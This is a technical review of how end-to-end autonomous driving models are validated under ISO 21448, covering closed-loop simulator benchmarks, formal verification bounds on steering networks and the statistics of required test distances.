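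Tests of the integrated system include driving in a simulator and on the road, adding noise or random changes to sensor inputs, and checking that a human driver can control the car when it misbehaves. These tests confirm that the elements of a modular car work together after each has passed alone, but for an end-to-end model they must also reveal weaknesses in sensing and planning.

Updating an end-to-end model usually requires more retesting than updating a modular system. Under ISO/PAS 21448:2019, a team repeats the test for every triggering condition known to cause hazardous behaviour on each release, but can reduce other testing if it has a good reason. A team with a modular system can often argue that a change to the planner did not affect the detector. A team with a single network can rarely argue this, because retraining can change the network's output in any scene.

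The fifth part turns test results into risk. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the standard requires developers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing for unknown ones. Suppose the car encounters the street with the van once every 100,000 km and hits the pedestrian in 2 out of 1,000 runs. The scenario then contributes one collision per 50 million km. The calculation uses only how often the scenario occurs and how the car behaves in it, so it works for any kind of model.

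Betschinske and colleagues distinguish the risk in a single scenario from the average risk to society. A low average can hide a systematic failure. A car that fails at random in 0.2% of runs has the same average failure rate as one that fails every time it is beside a type of van that appears in 0.2% of runs. Under the 2019 document, the second case is unacceptable even when the average meets the target, as with an emergency braking system that always brakes too hard at a particular structure. An end-to-end model has no detector output to check, so a team may have to vary the runs to find out that the van triggers the failure.

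### Readable outputs as a substitute for sensing tests

A team using a model like UniAD could run the sensing tests on its boxes and maps, and count a correct box around the pedestrian as a pass. This works only if the model still produces those outputs while the car drives. Guan and colleagues note that some models use such outputs only to help with training, and output only a path once deployed.

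Some evidence supports this approach. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) compares versions of TransFuser, a model that can label a map of its surroundings as well as plan a path. Each version used a different large vision network to provide a training target. The versions ranked in broadly the same order by map quality as by planning score, although the planning scores came from versions trained without map labels. A developer could reasonably use map quality to choose between versions, but the link is only between average scores.

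A sensing test can pass an end-to-end model in a scene where it crashes and fail it in one where it drives safely, because the model's readable output and its planned path can disagree. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) examined failures of driving models in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One model, TransFuser++, combines a camera with lidar and displays the objects it detects. When vehicles blocked the whole road, it correctly detected a vehicle but planned to continue at full speed and crashed. When cars were parked at unusual angles, it often displayed them at the usual angle but sometimes still steered around them safely.

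The crash does not prove that the planner ignored the detected vehicle. It may have used the detection and still chosen the wrong speed, as a poorly specified modular planner might. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) gives a way to state the difference. Let $S$ be the perceived state of the scene, $Y$ the planned path and $C$ the context, including the weather, the road layout and biases in the data. Because $C$ influences both $S$ and $Y$, the two can be correlated even if the planner makes little use of $S$. A model that imitates drivers learns

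$$P(Y\mid S),$$

the distribution of paths that went with that perceived state in the recordings. To know whether the path depends on the perceived pedestrian, a team needs

$$P(Y\mid \mathrm{do}(S)),$$

the distribution of paths when someone sets the perceived state and leaves the context alone.

If most pedestrians in the training data step out at marked crossings, a model could learn to brake for the stripes on the road while still displaying a correct box around every pedestrian. It would pass a sensing test and a driving test at any marked crossing, but fail to brake for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van where there is no crossing.

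Changing a model's internal features can show whether its planner uses them. *Exploring the Causality* describes randomly masking the bird's-eye-view features that its model passes to the planner, and concludes that they carry information the car needs to drive safely. This test is coarse because it disturbs the whole scene. To use a bounding box as evidence that the planner is responding to a particular pedestrian, a team would have to remove that pedestrian from the features, keep everything else, and check that the car no longer brakes.

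### Open-loop and closed-loop scores

The simplest way to score a planned path is to compare it with a human driver's. Over $T$ time steps, the average displacement error is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t-p_t\rVert,$$

where $\hat{p}_t$ is the planned position and $p_t$ is the driver's recorded position. This open-loop test is cheap and uses real sensor data, but it penalises a safe path that differs from the recording. Guan and colleagues also describe a shortcut that it allows: a model can rely heavily on the car's own motion and make little use of the cameras. If the human driver has already begun to brake for the pedestrian, the falling speed gives away much of the answer.

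As in training, the average error gives rare scenes little weight. If a model's path is 5 m off in one scene out of 10,000 and perfect in the rest, the average error is half a millimetre.

NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recordings of real driving, improves on this by scoring the planned path for safety, progress and comfort. A path can therefore score well without matching the human driver's. However, other road users move as they did in the recording, whatever the tested car does, so a cyclist will not swerve to avoid it. The model also never has to recover from a position its own mistake created.

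Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA, has become the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026). Each of its 220 routes tests one driving ability in one difficult situation. Models receive a driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other infractions, and are also scored on success rate, efficiency and comfort. *Comfortably Stuck* also reports that the benchmark's controller steers towards a target point, overriding the model's steering. A good result therefore depends on both the model and the controller, and a team that uses a different controller in a real car cannot assume that the result still holds.

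*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) examines how well NAVSIM scores predict Bench2Drive results. Guan and colleagues summarise such comparisons as showing that safety-aware scores can track closed-loop driving scores better than displacement error does, but that some models still rank differently in the two kinds of test. NAVSIM is therefore a reasonable way to screen many versions of a model before running slower closed-loop tests.

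Neither benchmark's average is a suitable pass criterion for clause 10, which concerns behaviour in particular hazardous scenarios. If a model drove 219 of Bench2Drive's 220 routes perfectly but hit a pedestrian on the last, and the collision halved its score for that route, it would still average 99.8 out of 100.

### Safe2Drive: work zones, jaywalkers and hidden pedestrians

Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Safe2Drive*, tested whether models that score highly on Bench2Drive also handle common hazards well. They built 100 new scenarios in CARLA. Seventy-five are work zones, with lane changes, merges, detours and exits modelled on a state transport authority's guidelines. Ten involve jaywalking pedestrians. The other 15 involve road users hidden from view, such as a child behind a stopped bus or a worker behind a construction vehicle. The models had already been trained in the test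 towns.

The researchers tested two publicly available models without retraining them. LEAD uses three cameras, lidar and radar, while SimLingo is a vision-language-action driving model that uses only camera images. Both did far worse on the new scenarios than on Bench2Drive. LEAD's driving score fell from 94.70 to 39.95 and its success rate from 82.10% to 37%. SimLingo's driving score fell from 85.07 to 41.00 and its success rate from 67.27% to 48%. LEAD's driving score was almost ten points higher than SimLingo's on Bench2Drive but about one point lower on the new scenarios.

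| Scenarios | LEAD score | LEAD success | LEAD collisions | SimLingo score | SimLingo success | SimLingo collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 work zones | 39.11 | 34.7% | 36.0% | 33.29 | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| 10 jaywalking | 40.64 | 40.0% | 70.0% | 55.76 | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| 15 hidden road users | 43.66 | 46.7% | 60.0% | 69.71 | 80.0% | 40.0% |
| All 100 | 39.95 | 37.0% | 43.0% | 41.00 | 48.0% | 45.0% |

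The collision columns give the share of routes with at least one collision. SimLingo succeeded in 12 of the 15 scenarios with hidden road users and collided in six, so at least three routes with collisions must have counted as successes. A safety engineer who looked only at the success rate would miss those collisions.

Sahu and colleagues therefore propose a stricter measure, the SafeDriving Score. It multiplies a route's score by 0.8 for each collision in which the car did not slow down during the preceding 20 frames, and by 0.5 for hitting a cone or similar object. It also penalises drifting from the correct part of the lane, then multiplies the average result by the share of driving segments that were smooth. The measure lowers LEAD's score from 39.95 to 11.85 and SimLingo's from 41.00 to 15.27, mostly because of the smoothness factor. The safety penalties alone lower the scores only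 to 36.88 and 37.58, respectively.

A developer can learn more from the individual violations than from the totals. In clear daylight, LEAD ran red lights on three of 34 routes and SimLingo on four. Because visibility was good, Sahu and colleagues suspect that the models are weak at deciding when a visible signal requires the car to stop. On stormy nights, SimLingo left its permitted lanes on 12 of 33 routes and hit fixed parts of the scene on 16, compared with six of 34 on clear days. LEAD did not have more of these collisions at night. At foggy dusk, its most frequent problem was getting stuck, which happened on 13 of 33 routes.

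In the weather comparison, the 34 clear, 33 foggy and 33 stormy routes add up to 100, so each scenario counts under only one kind of weather. Some of the apparent effect of a storm may therefore come from harder routes. To identify the storm as a triggering condition, a team would also have to run the same scenario in clear weather.

In one example, which resembles the late braking on the street with the van, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. The child became visible to LEAD's cameras 1.2 seconds before the collision. LEAD alternated between braking and accelerating, then hit the child at 20.7 km/h. With SimLingo, the child became visible 0.65 seconds before the collision and was hit at 35.9 km/h.

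If SimLingo held that speed from the moment the child became visible, the child was about 6.5 m away at that moment. Braking at 8 m/s² with no delay would have stopped the car in 6.2 m. Faster detection would therefore have helped little, and SimLingo needed to approach more slowly. An evaluator can distinguish late detection from excessive approach speed using the speed trace, but not using a score based only on the collision.

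### From the simulator to the road

ISO notes that only a simulation can model a complete and accurate scene, whereas on a real road both sensors and human drivers perceive the scene imperfectly. In these tests, a simulator therefore gives the exact position of a hidden child, without risk of injury to anyone.

It is much harder to find out whether a model would behave the same way on a real road as in simulation. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that recreates real traffic scenes in CARLA, does not include a controlled comparison of end-to-end models on the road. Traffic at a real junction never repeats itself exactly, and directing it for an experiment could endanger other people. A road comparison would also require resolving differences between the simulated sensors and a real car's, and connecting the models to real controls.

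*Sim2Val* (2025) provides more encouraging evidence, based on recordings of an end-to-end model driving a car on public roads. For selected events such as intersections, bends and stops, the researchers replayed two seconds of the recording and then ran the simulation in a closed loop for eight seconds. They compared the simulated and real drives on measures such as how well the car kept to the centre of its lane and how close it was to the nearest road user at the end. The two sets of results were highly correlated.

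A high correlation lets a team combine a few real drives with many simulated ones. At best, this can reduce the variance of an estimated average to $1-\rho^2$ of its original value, where $\rho$ is the correlation, or to 19% for a correlation of 0.9. The real drives also correct for a simulator that is consistently too optimistic, but a team has no real drives of a child running into the road to use for this correction. *Sim2Val* therefore supports using simulation for ordinary manoeuvres, but gives much weaker support for trusting a simulated pass in an emergency.

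Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simulator and argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. "Necessary" is probably too strong, since a model trained on real images might fail in CARLA only because the images look artificial. Even so, a failure there gives a developer a specific scene to investigate.

### Small changes to a scenario the car has passed

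If a model passes a test with a white van, a team can use equivalence classes, one of the 2019 document's methods for deriving tests, to infer that it would also pass with a grey one. The team groups inputs that the system should handle the same way, tests examples from each group, and assumes the results hold for the rest.

*Fail2Drive* tests this assumption with 100 pairs of routes. One route in each pair contains a familiar CARLA scenario, and the other has the same location and traffic conditions with one targeted change. The success rates of seven learned models were on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the changed routes than on the familiar ones.

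| Model | Success on original routes | Success on altered routes |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based reference driver | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The reference driver follows hand-written rules and gets exact information from the simulator, so its results show that nearly all the altered routes were still drivable. *Safe2Drive* has no comparable check, which makes its drop in scores harder to interpret. PlanT 2.0 is a learned planner, and its score fell more than any other model's in the study even though it also receives the exact positions of objects. In one set of scenes, it changed lanes correctly at a construction site with traffic cones. When the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign, its combined score fell from 100 to zero. An engineer would probably have put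 both sites in the same equivalence class, but PlanT 2.0's lane change evidently depended more on the cones than on the blocked lane.

The performance loss depended heavily on the type of change. The four strongest models lost an average of 53.6% of their combined score when the altered scene demanded unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. SimLingo collided in 87% of scenes where pedestrians walked along its lane, though it had handled the original version almost perfectly. The average loss was only 7.2% when the model had to slow down or stop for something that looked different. Stickers, snow or other textures on stop signs did not affect three of the four models.

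A pass shows that one version of a model, with one controller, behaved acceptably in the scene as tested. It can also be good evidence about some altered scenes, but the team needs further tests to learn which changes matter to that model. More test runs can cover more variations, but some values will always remain untested, such as a sun angle between two tested ones. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) uses formal verification to calculate limits on a steering network's output across a whole range of inputs.

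## Proving limits on a steering network between tested conditions

Formal verification proves a limit on a network's output for every input in a mathematically described set. If a model has passed one driving test in clear weather and another in thick fog, the set can cover the range between the two. *Testing Between the Test Cases* applies this method to small steering networks in CARLA. It proves limits on their steering output, which is a much narrower result than proving that the car is safe in fog.

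### How bound propagation works

Bound propagation starts with a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that the output cannot leave. Much of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, which are easy to bound. The harder part is the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If its input $z$ can lie anywhere between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the method encloses the function between two straight lines:

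$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

With $l=-1$ and $u=3$, the upper line allows an output of 0.75 at $z=0$, where the true output is 0. Gaps like this add up over the layers and make the final range wider than the true range.

The lines are still much better than recording only a minimum and maximum for each neuron, because they preserve the relationships between neurons. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and let two neurons compute $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. Each neuron's output lies between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between −4 and 4. But the sum is just $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2, and a method that carries the linear expressions forward finds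 this exactly. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, for a perception network developed by Audi, minimum and maximum values alone often gave bounds too loose to be useful.

The steering study uses CROWN, an established algorithm that builds linear bounds of this kind. The output range it computes includes every output the network can produce for the input set, but may be wider than necessary. If the range lies inside a safe limit, the network stays within that limit for every input in the set. If the range extends past the limit, either the network breaks the limit for some input or the bound is too loose. Splitting the inputs into smaller sets and bounding each separately gives tighter bounds.

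### From the width of a lane to a steering limit

At each of a series of camera positions along a road, the researchers rendered a clear image and a degraded one, showing fog, night or low sun. They then defined every mixture of the two:

$$x(s)=x_{\text{clear}}+s\,(x_{\text{degraded}}-x_{\text{clear}}),\qquad 0\le s\le 1.$$

Even the smallest network takes 7,056 numbers as input (84 by 28 pixels in three colours), but the bounds stay tight because only the strength $s$ is unknown. The researchers divided the range of $s$ into 16 pieces at each position. With four pieces, the bound in one case was 1.07 times the limit.

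The limit itself comes from the width of the lane. The simulated lane is 3.5 m wide and the car, a Tesla Model 3, is 2.164 m wide including its mirrors. A centred car therefore has half the difference, 0.668 m, on each side. Now suppose the car travels at speed $v$ with a constant steering error $\Delta\delta$. For small angles and a wheelbase $L$, its heading drifts at a rate of $v\,\Delta\delta/L$. After a time $T$, this drift has carried the car sideways by

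$$y=\frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta.$$

Setting $y$ to 0.668 m and solving for the error gives the steering tolerance. The network expresses steering as a fraction of its maximum angle $\delta_{\max}$, which is 70° or 1.222 radians, so the tolerance is

$$\delta_{\text{tol}}=\frac{2L\times 0.668}{v^2T^2\,\delta_{\max}}=\frac{2\times 3.005\times 0.668}{8.9408^2\times 1.85^2\times 1.222}=0.0120.$$

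This is a steering angle of about 0.84°. A separate controller holds the speed constant at 8.9408 m/s (20 mph). The 1.85 seconds represents how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane.

An error in a single frame does little harm if the next frame reverses it. The researchers therefore compare the tolerance with an average over the whole route. At each of 133 positions on the arterial road, they calculate how far the degraded image can move the steering from the network's output on the clear image, then average the results. A model is certified for a condition if this average stays within the tolerance in both directions, however the condition's strength varies from position to position. In this field, "certified" means that a bound stays within its limit and does not imply official approval.

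Ten strengths at each of the 133 positions would give $10^{133}$ combinations, far too many to test by driving. The positions do not interact, so the worst possible average is the average of the worst values at each position. The verifier therefore solves 133 small problems and averages the results, which takes only minutes.

### Results on two roads

The researchers trained two networks for each road, one on clear images only and one on all four conditions. They ran each network in closed loop for three laps per condition and compared the outcome with the calculation. The clear condition is left out here because its deviation from itself is zero by definition.

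| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, four conditions | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, four conditions | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

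All six highway verdicts match how the cars drove, but the researchers chose $T$ from the steering bias at which cars began to leave the lane on that same highway, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The arterial road is the fairer test because they reused $T$ there unchanged, and four of its six verdicts match.

On the arterial road, the clear-trained model's average steering bias was within tolerance at full-strength fog and low sun but exceeded it at intermediate strengths, so a check at full strength alone would have missed both failures. In fog, the bias was 0.69 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.01 times at a strength of 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60.

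*Testing Between the Test Cases* attributes the model's failed laps to these peaks, but the car left its lane in fog and low sun at full strength, where the calculated bias was within the tolerance. The calculation ruled out the right model but did not detect what made it fail. Averaging may be one reason. If a model steers too far left by twice the tolerance on half the route and too far right by the same amount on the other half, its average bias is zero, although either error would take the car out of its lane. Another possible reason is that a car that has started to drift views the road from positions that were not among the 133.

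The two mismatches involve the model trained on all four conditions, which drove cleanly in fog and at night but was not certified for either. The researchers found specific sequences of strengths that took the average steering bias to 1.179 and −1.210 times the tolerance, so a loose bound does not explain the failed certification. In these sequences, the strength changes from one position to the next, always to a value that pushes the steering the same way. A simulated lap has one strength throughout, and no single strength broke the limit. The drive tests only the sequence in which every strength is 1, while the proof has to hold for all sequences. Real fog can be patchy, so it is reasonable to ask for a proof that covers changing strengths, but fog is very unlikely to thicken and thin at just the wrong places for 133 positions in a row.

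The verdicts are also weak evidence of how well a model drives. The model strayed 0.67 m from the lane centre in low sun, where it was certified, and used up the entire margin, but it never strayed more than 0.30 m at night, where it was not certified. The calculation measures only the change from the model's own steering in clear conditions, so it leaves out errors the model makes in all weather.

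### One fitted constant and many artificial images

The highway verdicts stay the same over a fairly wide range of $T$, which includes the 1.5 seconds or so that human drivers need to react to a surprise. Some arterial results are more sensitive to $T$. Because the tolerance depends on $T^2$, reducing $T$ from 1.85 to 1.83 seconds would bring the clear-trained model's fog result of 1.01 within the limit. At 1.5 seconds, the sequences that ruled out certificates for fog and night would also fall within the limit. The low-sun result of 1.87 would drop to 1.23 but still exceed the limit, so it is the more convincing example of a failure between tested strengths.

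The tolerance also shrinks with the square of speed. At 70 mph, with the same $T$, it would be about a twelfth as large, or 0.07° of steering. A certificate for the "highway" at 20 mph therefore does not cover motorway driving.

The mixed images have a more basic problem, because a half-strength blend doesn't show what half as much fog would look like. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones. If full fog leaves 80% of the contrast of an object 10 m away and 33% at 50 m, fog of half the density would leave 89% and 57%, but a half-strength blend leaves 90% and 66%. At night the simulator turns on the car's headlights, so a half-strength blend of day and night images shows half-bright headlights on a half-lit road, which matches no time of day.

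The researchers had already found that a network can be sensitive to these differences, even when they seem small. They first tried a standard formula for fog, which reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. Nobody has shown that the network reacts to a blend at 0.41 as it would to real or simulated fog of some intermediate density. The researchers leave driving tests of the predicted failures to future work.

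"Low sun" in this study also differs from the glare in the example of the pedestrian and the van. The sun is so low that the terrain shades the whole road, and the study lists glare among the conditions still to be added. The method would also be hard to apply to the pedestrian, because blending an image of an empty street with one that includes a pedestrian produces a half-transparent person. The safety test would need to change too, because it rewards a model for behaving as it did on the clear image, and a model should behave differently when a pedestrian is present.

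### Larger networks

The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, and the researchers kept them small so they could verify them. Verification tools have made real but uneven progress on larger networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, but many of the problems involve networks that their proposers had shrunk or simplified. The vision transformers, a type of network now common in image processing, have at most 76,000 parameters. The object detector takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and has a much smaller core than the original. One image classifier has 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it concern changes to a single pixel.

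Memory is one obstacle to proving these limits. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the calculation across two graphics processors and halved the peak memory on each, but this made the bounds much looser for deeper networks. A second method left the bounds unchanged but reduced peak memory by only 34 to 39%. Even with extra hardware, a method that always gives a definite answer may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

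Loose bounds are another obstacle to proofs, particularly with camera images. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) checks whether small disturbances to dashcam images could make a network break common-sense rules about road scenes, when it obeyed those rules on the original images. Across five disturbance sizes, the method proved that the network would keep obeying the rules for 96.82%, 92.68%, 82.64%, 6.21% and 0% of images. Because the method uses approximate bounds, the network may still obey the rules on images without a proof.

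Some researchers avoid bounding thousands of pixels by putting an image generator in front of the driving network and bounding the generator's few inputs. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) applies this method to two steering networks in CARLA, using eight numbers to describe each image. The method could prove, for example, that a network steers right for every generated image of a right turn. The proofs usually took less than a second, about a tenth of the time needed for pixel-by-pixel bounds. One network failed a stricter steering requirement once the brightness varied by 20%.

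*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends the approach to a closed loop. Its image generator takes the state of the car and physical conditions such as lighting, and the verifier follows the car's motion through repeated cycles of image, braking and new position. In a benchmark of emergency braking with colour images, the method resolved over 80% of the starting states, a figure that includes states from which it found a crash as well as those it proved safe. Of these studies, it is the closest to the late-braking problem, and it removes the need to average separate frames. The proofs in both approaches apply to the generator's images, so a developer must also show that the generator reproduces what the real camera would see.

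None of these studies bounds the planned path of a model like UniAD or a driving VLA. For now, a developer who wants this kind of proof has to use a small network or verify only a small part of a large one.

### Bounds in a SOTIF argument

For clause 10, a calculated bound can replace part of an assumption about equivalence classes. When a model has passed at two strengths of a disturbance, a team can prove a limit for every strength in between instead of assuming that the model responds to them all alike. The search for the worst strength is also useful in clause 7, because it gives engineers specific conditions to drive next, such as low sun at a strength of 0.60. They can repeat the search within minutes after retraining the network, but an outside assessor would need access to the weights to do the same.

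A safety case that relies on a proof also needs evidence that the verification tool is sound. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results, or failures claimed without a valid counterexample, from eight of the 13 tools. The winning tool had one such result, and another had 94.

Bounds contribute much less to clause 11, because a verifier can only cover a condition that someone has thought of and described mathematically, which nobody can do for an unknown scenario. A bound also doesn't measure how often a condition occurs, so it cannot replace evidence from distance driven.

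A bound also doesn't explain a decision, even though the calculation uses every weight in the network. The calculation gives lower and upper limits on the steering as the strength changes, but it doesn't show what in the image the steering depends on. The model certified for low sun on the arterial road might follow the lane markings, the kerb or a row of trees beside the route, and the limits could be the same in each case. An engineer who doesn't know which of these the model follows has no basis for extending the certificate to a road without trees.

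The researchers trained networks for both roads in the same way, yet the model trained on all four conditions was certified for fog on the highway but not on the arterial road. They ruled out network size and image resolution as the explanation, which left the road itself. The arterial road has more straight sections but tighter bends, with a minimum radius of 22 to 27 m compared with 45 to 63 m on the highway. The bounds show that fog affects steering more on the arterial road, but not whether the bends are the reason.

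## Estimating the risk from unknown scenarios

Clause 11 deals with hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified, so a developer cannot test them one by one. As Reichenbächer and colleagues quote it, the clause requires evidence that the residual risk from these scenarios "meets the acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence". The verification and validation work as a whole must also cover a representative range of the possible scenarios. ISO suggests methods such as long-term fleet testing, exploratory driving on real roads, and varying scenario parameters systematically or at random. Fleet testing supports a statistical argument that if a car drives far enough without a hazardous event, such events are probably rare.

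### How far a car must drive without an event

The worked example in Annex C of ISO 21448 is about an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. The annex uses human driving as the benchmark, so unintended braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that people cause. Dividing the total distance driven in a market by the number of these collisions gives the average distance between them, and a safety factor can make the criterion stricter. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this benchmark is cautious because not every unintended braking leads to a collision. However, it is also lenient because the system cannot prevent every rear-end collision that people cause.

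Let $A$ be the acceptable rate of events per kilometre. The annex assumes that events follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events with a constant average rate. A car whose true rate is exactly $A$ then has a probability of $e^{-A\tau}$ of driving a distance $\tau$ without an event. The developer wants this probability to be no higher than a small value $\alpha$, the significance level, so that an unacceptable car rarely passes by luck. Solving for the distance gives

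$$\tau=-\frac{\ln\alpha}{A}.$$

If the criterion is one event per 10 million km and $\alpha$ is 5%, the car must drive

$$\tau=\frac{2.996}{10^{-7}}\approx 30\ \text{million km}$$

without an event. A hundred test cars that each cover 100,000 km a year would need three years. The standard does not prescribe a confidence level, which is $1-\alpha$. The 67% in ISO's own example would reduce the distance to 11 million km, while 99% would raise it to 46 million km. (ISO's annex uses the symbol $\alpha$ for the confidence itself, so the formula looks slightly different there.)

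If an event occurs before the end, the car fails the test. Depending on how severe the event could have been, the developer must modify the system and then start a new test. The developer cannot just keep driving, because that gives a bad car a second chance to pass. A car exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test, but almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of two.

A developer could instead decide in advance to tolerate one event, which raises the required distance to 47 million km. This may be worthwhile because the event-free test rejects many cars whose event rate is below the acceptable rate. A car with half the acceptable rate passes only 22% of the time, and a car with a tenth of it passes 74% of the time. The developer still cannot ignore the tolerated event, because it reveals a hazardous scenario, and Putze and colleagues quote a further condition from clause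 7 that no known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users.

### Constant rates, independent events and representative routes

The formula holds only if the rate is constant, the events are independent and the test routes resemble later use. Crash reports show how rough the assumption of a constant rate can be. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) combines US crash reports for the robotaxi operator Waymo, from June 2025 to April 2026, with estimates of how far its cars drove in four cities. Dividing the number of reported crashes by the estimated distance gives the following rates.

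| City | Reported crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 |

The Austin rate is probably too high because the estimate allocates miles by each city's share of Waymo's total since the service began, which understates recent driving in a newer, growing market. The reports also include crashes that other drivers caused. Even so, the rate in San Francisco was more than twice the rate in Phoenix, so an estimate based on test driving mostly in Phoenix would be too low for San Francisco.

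Independence is also doubtful, because every car in a fleet runs the same network and one foggy morning can cause several events within an hour. Repetition is another problem, because 300,000 laps of a 100 km circuit add up to 30 million km but provide little evidence about other roads. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats each mile as one trial and examines how much confidence a series of possibly correlated trials justifies.

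### Splitting harm into exposure, controllability and severity

Annex C also shows how to shorten the distance. An acceptance criterion usually limits harm, but most hazardous behaviour harms nobody, so a developer can allow the behaviour to occur more often than the harm. The annex writes the acceptable rate of harm as

$$A_H=R_{HB}\cdot P(E\mid HB)\cdot P(C\mid E)\cdot P(S\mid C).$$

Here $R_{HB}$ is the acceptable rate of the hazardous behaviour. The other terms are the probabilities that the behaviour occurs where it could do harm ($E$), that nobody can then control the situation ($C$), and that the result is severe enough to count ($S$).

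Suppose a car brakes for no reason. The probability that another vehicle is following closely might be 0.1, that its driver cannot stop in time 0.5, and that the collision injures someone 0.2. Multiplying these gives a 0.01 probability that the braking causes an injury. If the acceptable rate is one injury per 10 million km, the car may brake for no reason once every 100,000 km, and the required event-free distance falls from 30 million km to about 300,000 km.

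The required test distance falls much less for late braking in front of a pedestrian, because this behaviour occurs only when a pedestrian is already in the car's path. If half of these events end in injury, the distance falls only to 15 million km.

Putze and colleagues find several faults in the annex's calculation. Each probability should depend on everything earlier in the chain, so severity should depend on exposure and the hazardous behaviour as well as on controllability. The annex also omits the sum over all hazardous behaviours that can cause the same harm. If the permitted injuries are split equally between unintended braking and unintended swerving, each behaviour needs twice the event-free distance.

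Their other objection, which matters most for an end-to-end driving model, is that the annex assumes the probabilities are known from field data, although they can depend on the system. Putze and colleagues give the example of a car that uses motorways more often and therefore meets more trucks. A new version of a driving model might drive in a different lane or brake more sharply, which would change how often a following driver can avoid a collision. If the true combined probability were 0.03 instead of 0.01, a car that only just met the derived limit would cause three times the acceptable number of injuries.

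### Splitting hazardous behaviour into trigger and response

A second calculation in the annex splits the hazardous behaviour itself:

$$E[HB]=P(HB\mid \text{trigger})\cdot E[\text{trigger}].$$

The expected rate of a bad behaviour is the rate of a condition necessary for it, multiplied by the probability of the behaviour when that condition holds. In ISO's example, a car can fail to detect an object only when an object is present. A team can estimate the two terms with different methods. If it allows an error probability of $\alpha_1$ for one and $\alpha_2$ for the other, the confidence in the combined estimate is at least $1-(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$.

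Suppose a car may brake late for a pedestrian at most once per 10 million km, and 10 million km of recorded traffic contain 100 cases of a pedestrian stepping out close ahead of a car. If the total permitted chance of error is 5% and half of it is assigned to estimating how often such cases occur, the true rate could be as high as 1.22 cases per 100,000 km. The car may therefore brake late in at most 0.82% of cases. Showing this with the remaining 2.5% requires about 450 such encounters without late braking. A team can stage these on a test track with a dummy instead of driving 30 million km to meet them by chance.

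The result depends on the choice of trigger. Low sun would be a poor choice because pedestrians also step out under grey skies, and a bound on failures in low sun covers only a danger the team has already identified. The trigger "a pedestrian steps out close ahead" covers all the late braking in question, but the 450 encounters then have to represent all such pedestrians, including those behind vans and in glare. The team could still miss scenarios it does not know about when choosing those encounters.

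*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) builds a fuller model on the same idea. Road hazards occur at random, and the car detects each one in time, detects it late or overlooks it. The paper estimates the frequency of hazards from data on human drivers, counting braking of at least 2 m/s² as a hazard. The dataset contains 2,870 changes from fast driving between junctions to such braking, so the estimate does not depend on rare crashes. The model attributes the car's failures to perception or to planning. With a single network, a team can measure only the combined probability of a bad response, but that is enough to estimate risk.

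### Ten ways to reduce test driving

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches to reducing the required distance and rated how well each works without knowledge of the system's internal structure. The last column below applies their ratings to end-to-end models.

| Approach | Internal knowledge needed | Use with an end-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the acceptance criterion | None | Yes, if the probabilities fit the current version |
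| Lowering the required confidence | None | Yes, but hard to justify |
| Sequential testing | None | Yes |
| Bayesian statistics | None | Yes, but there is little basis for an optimistic starting belief |
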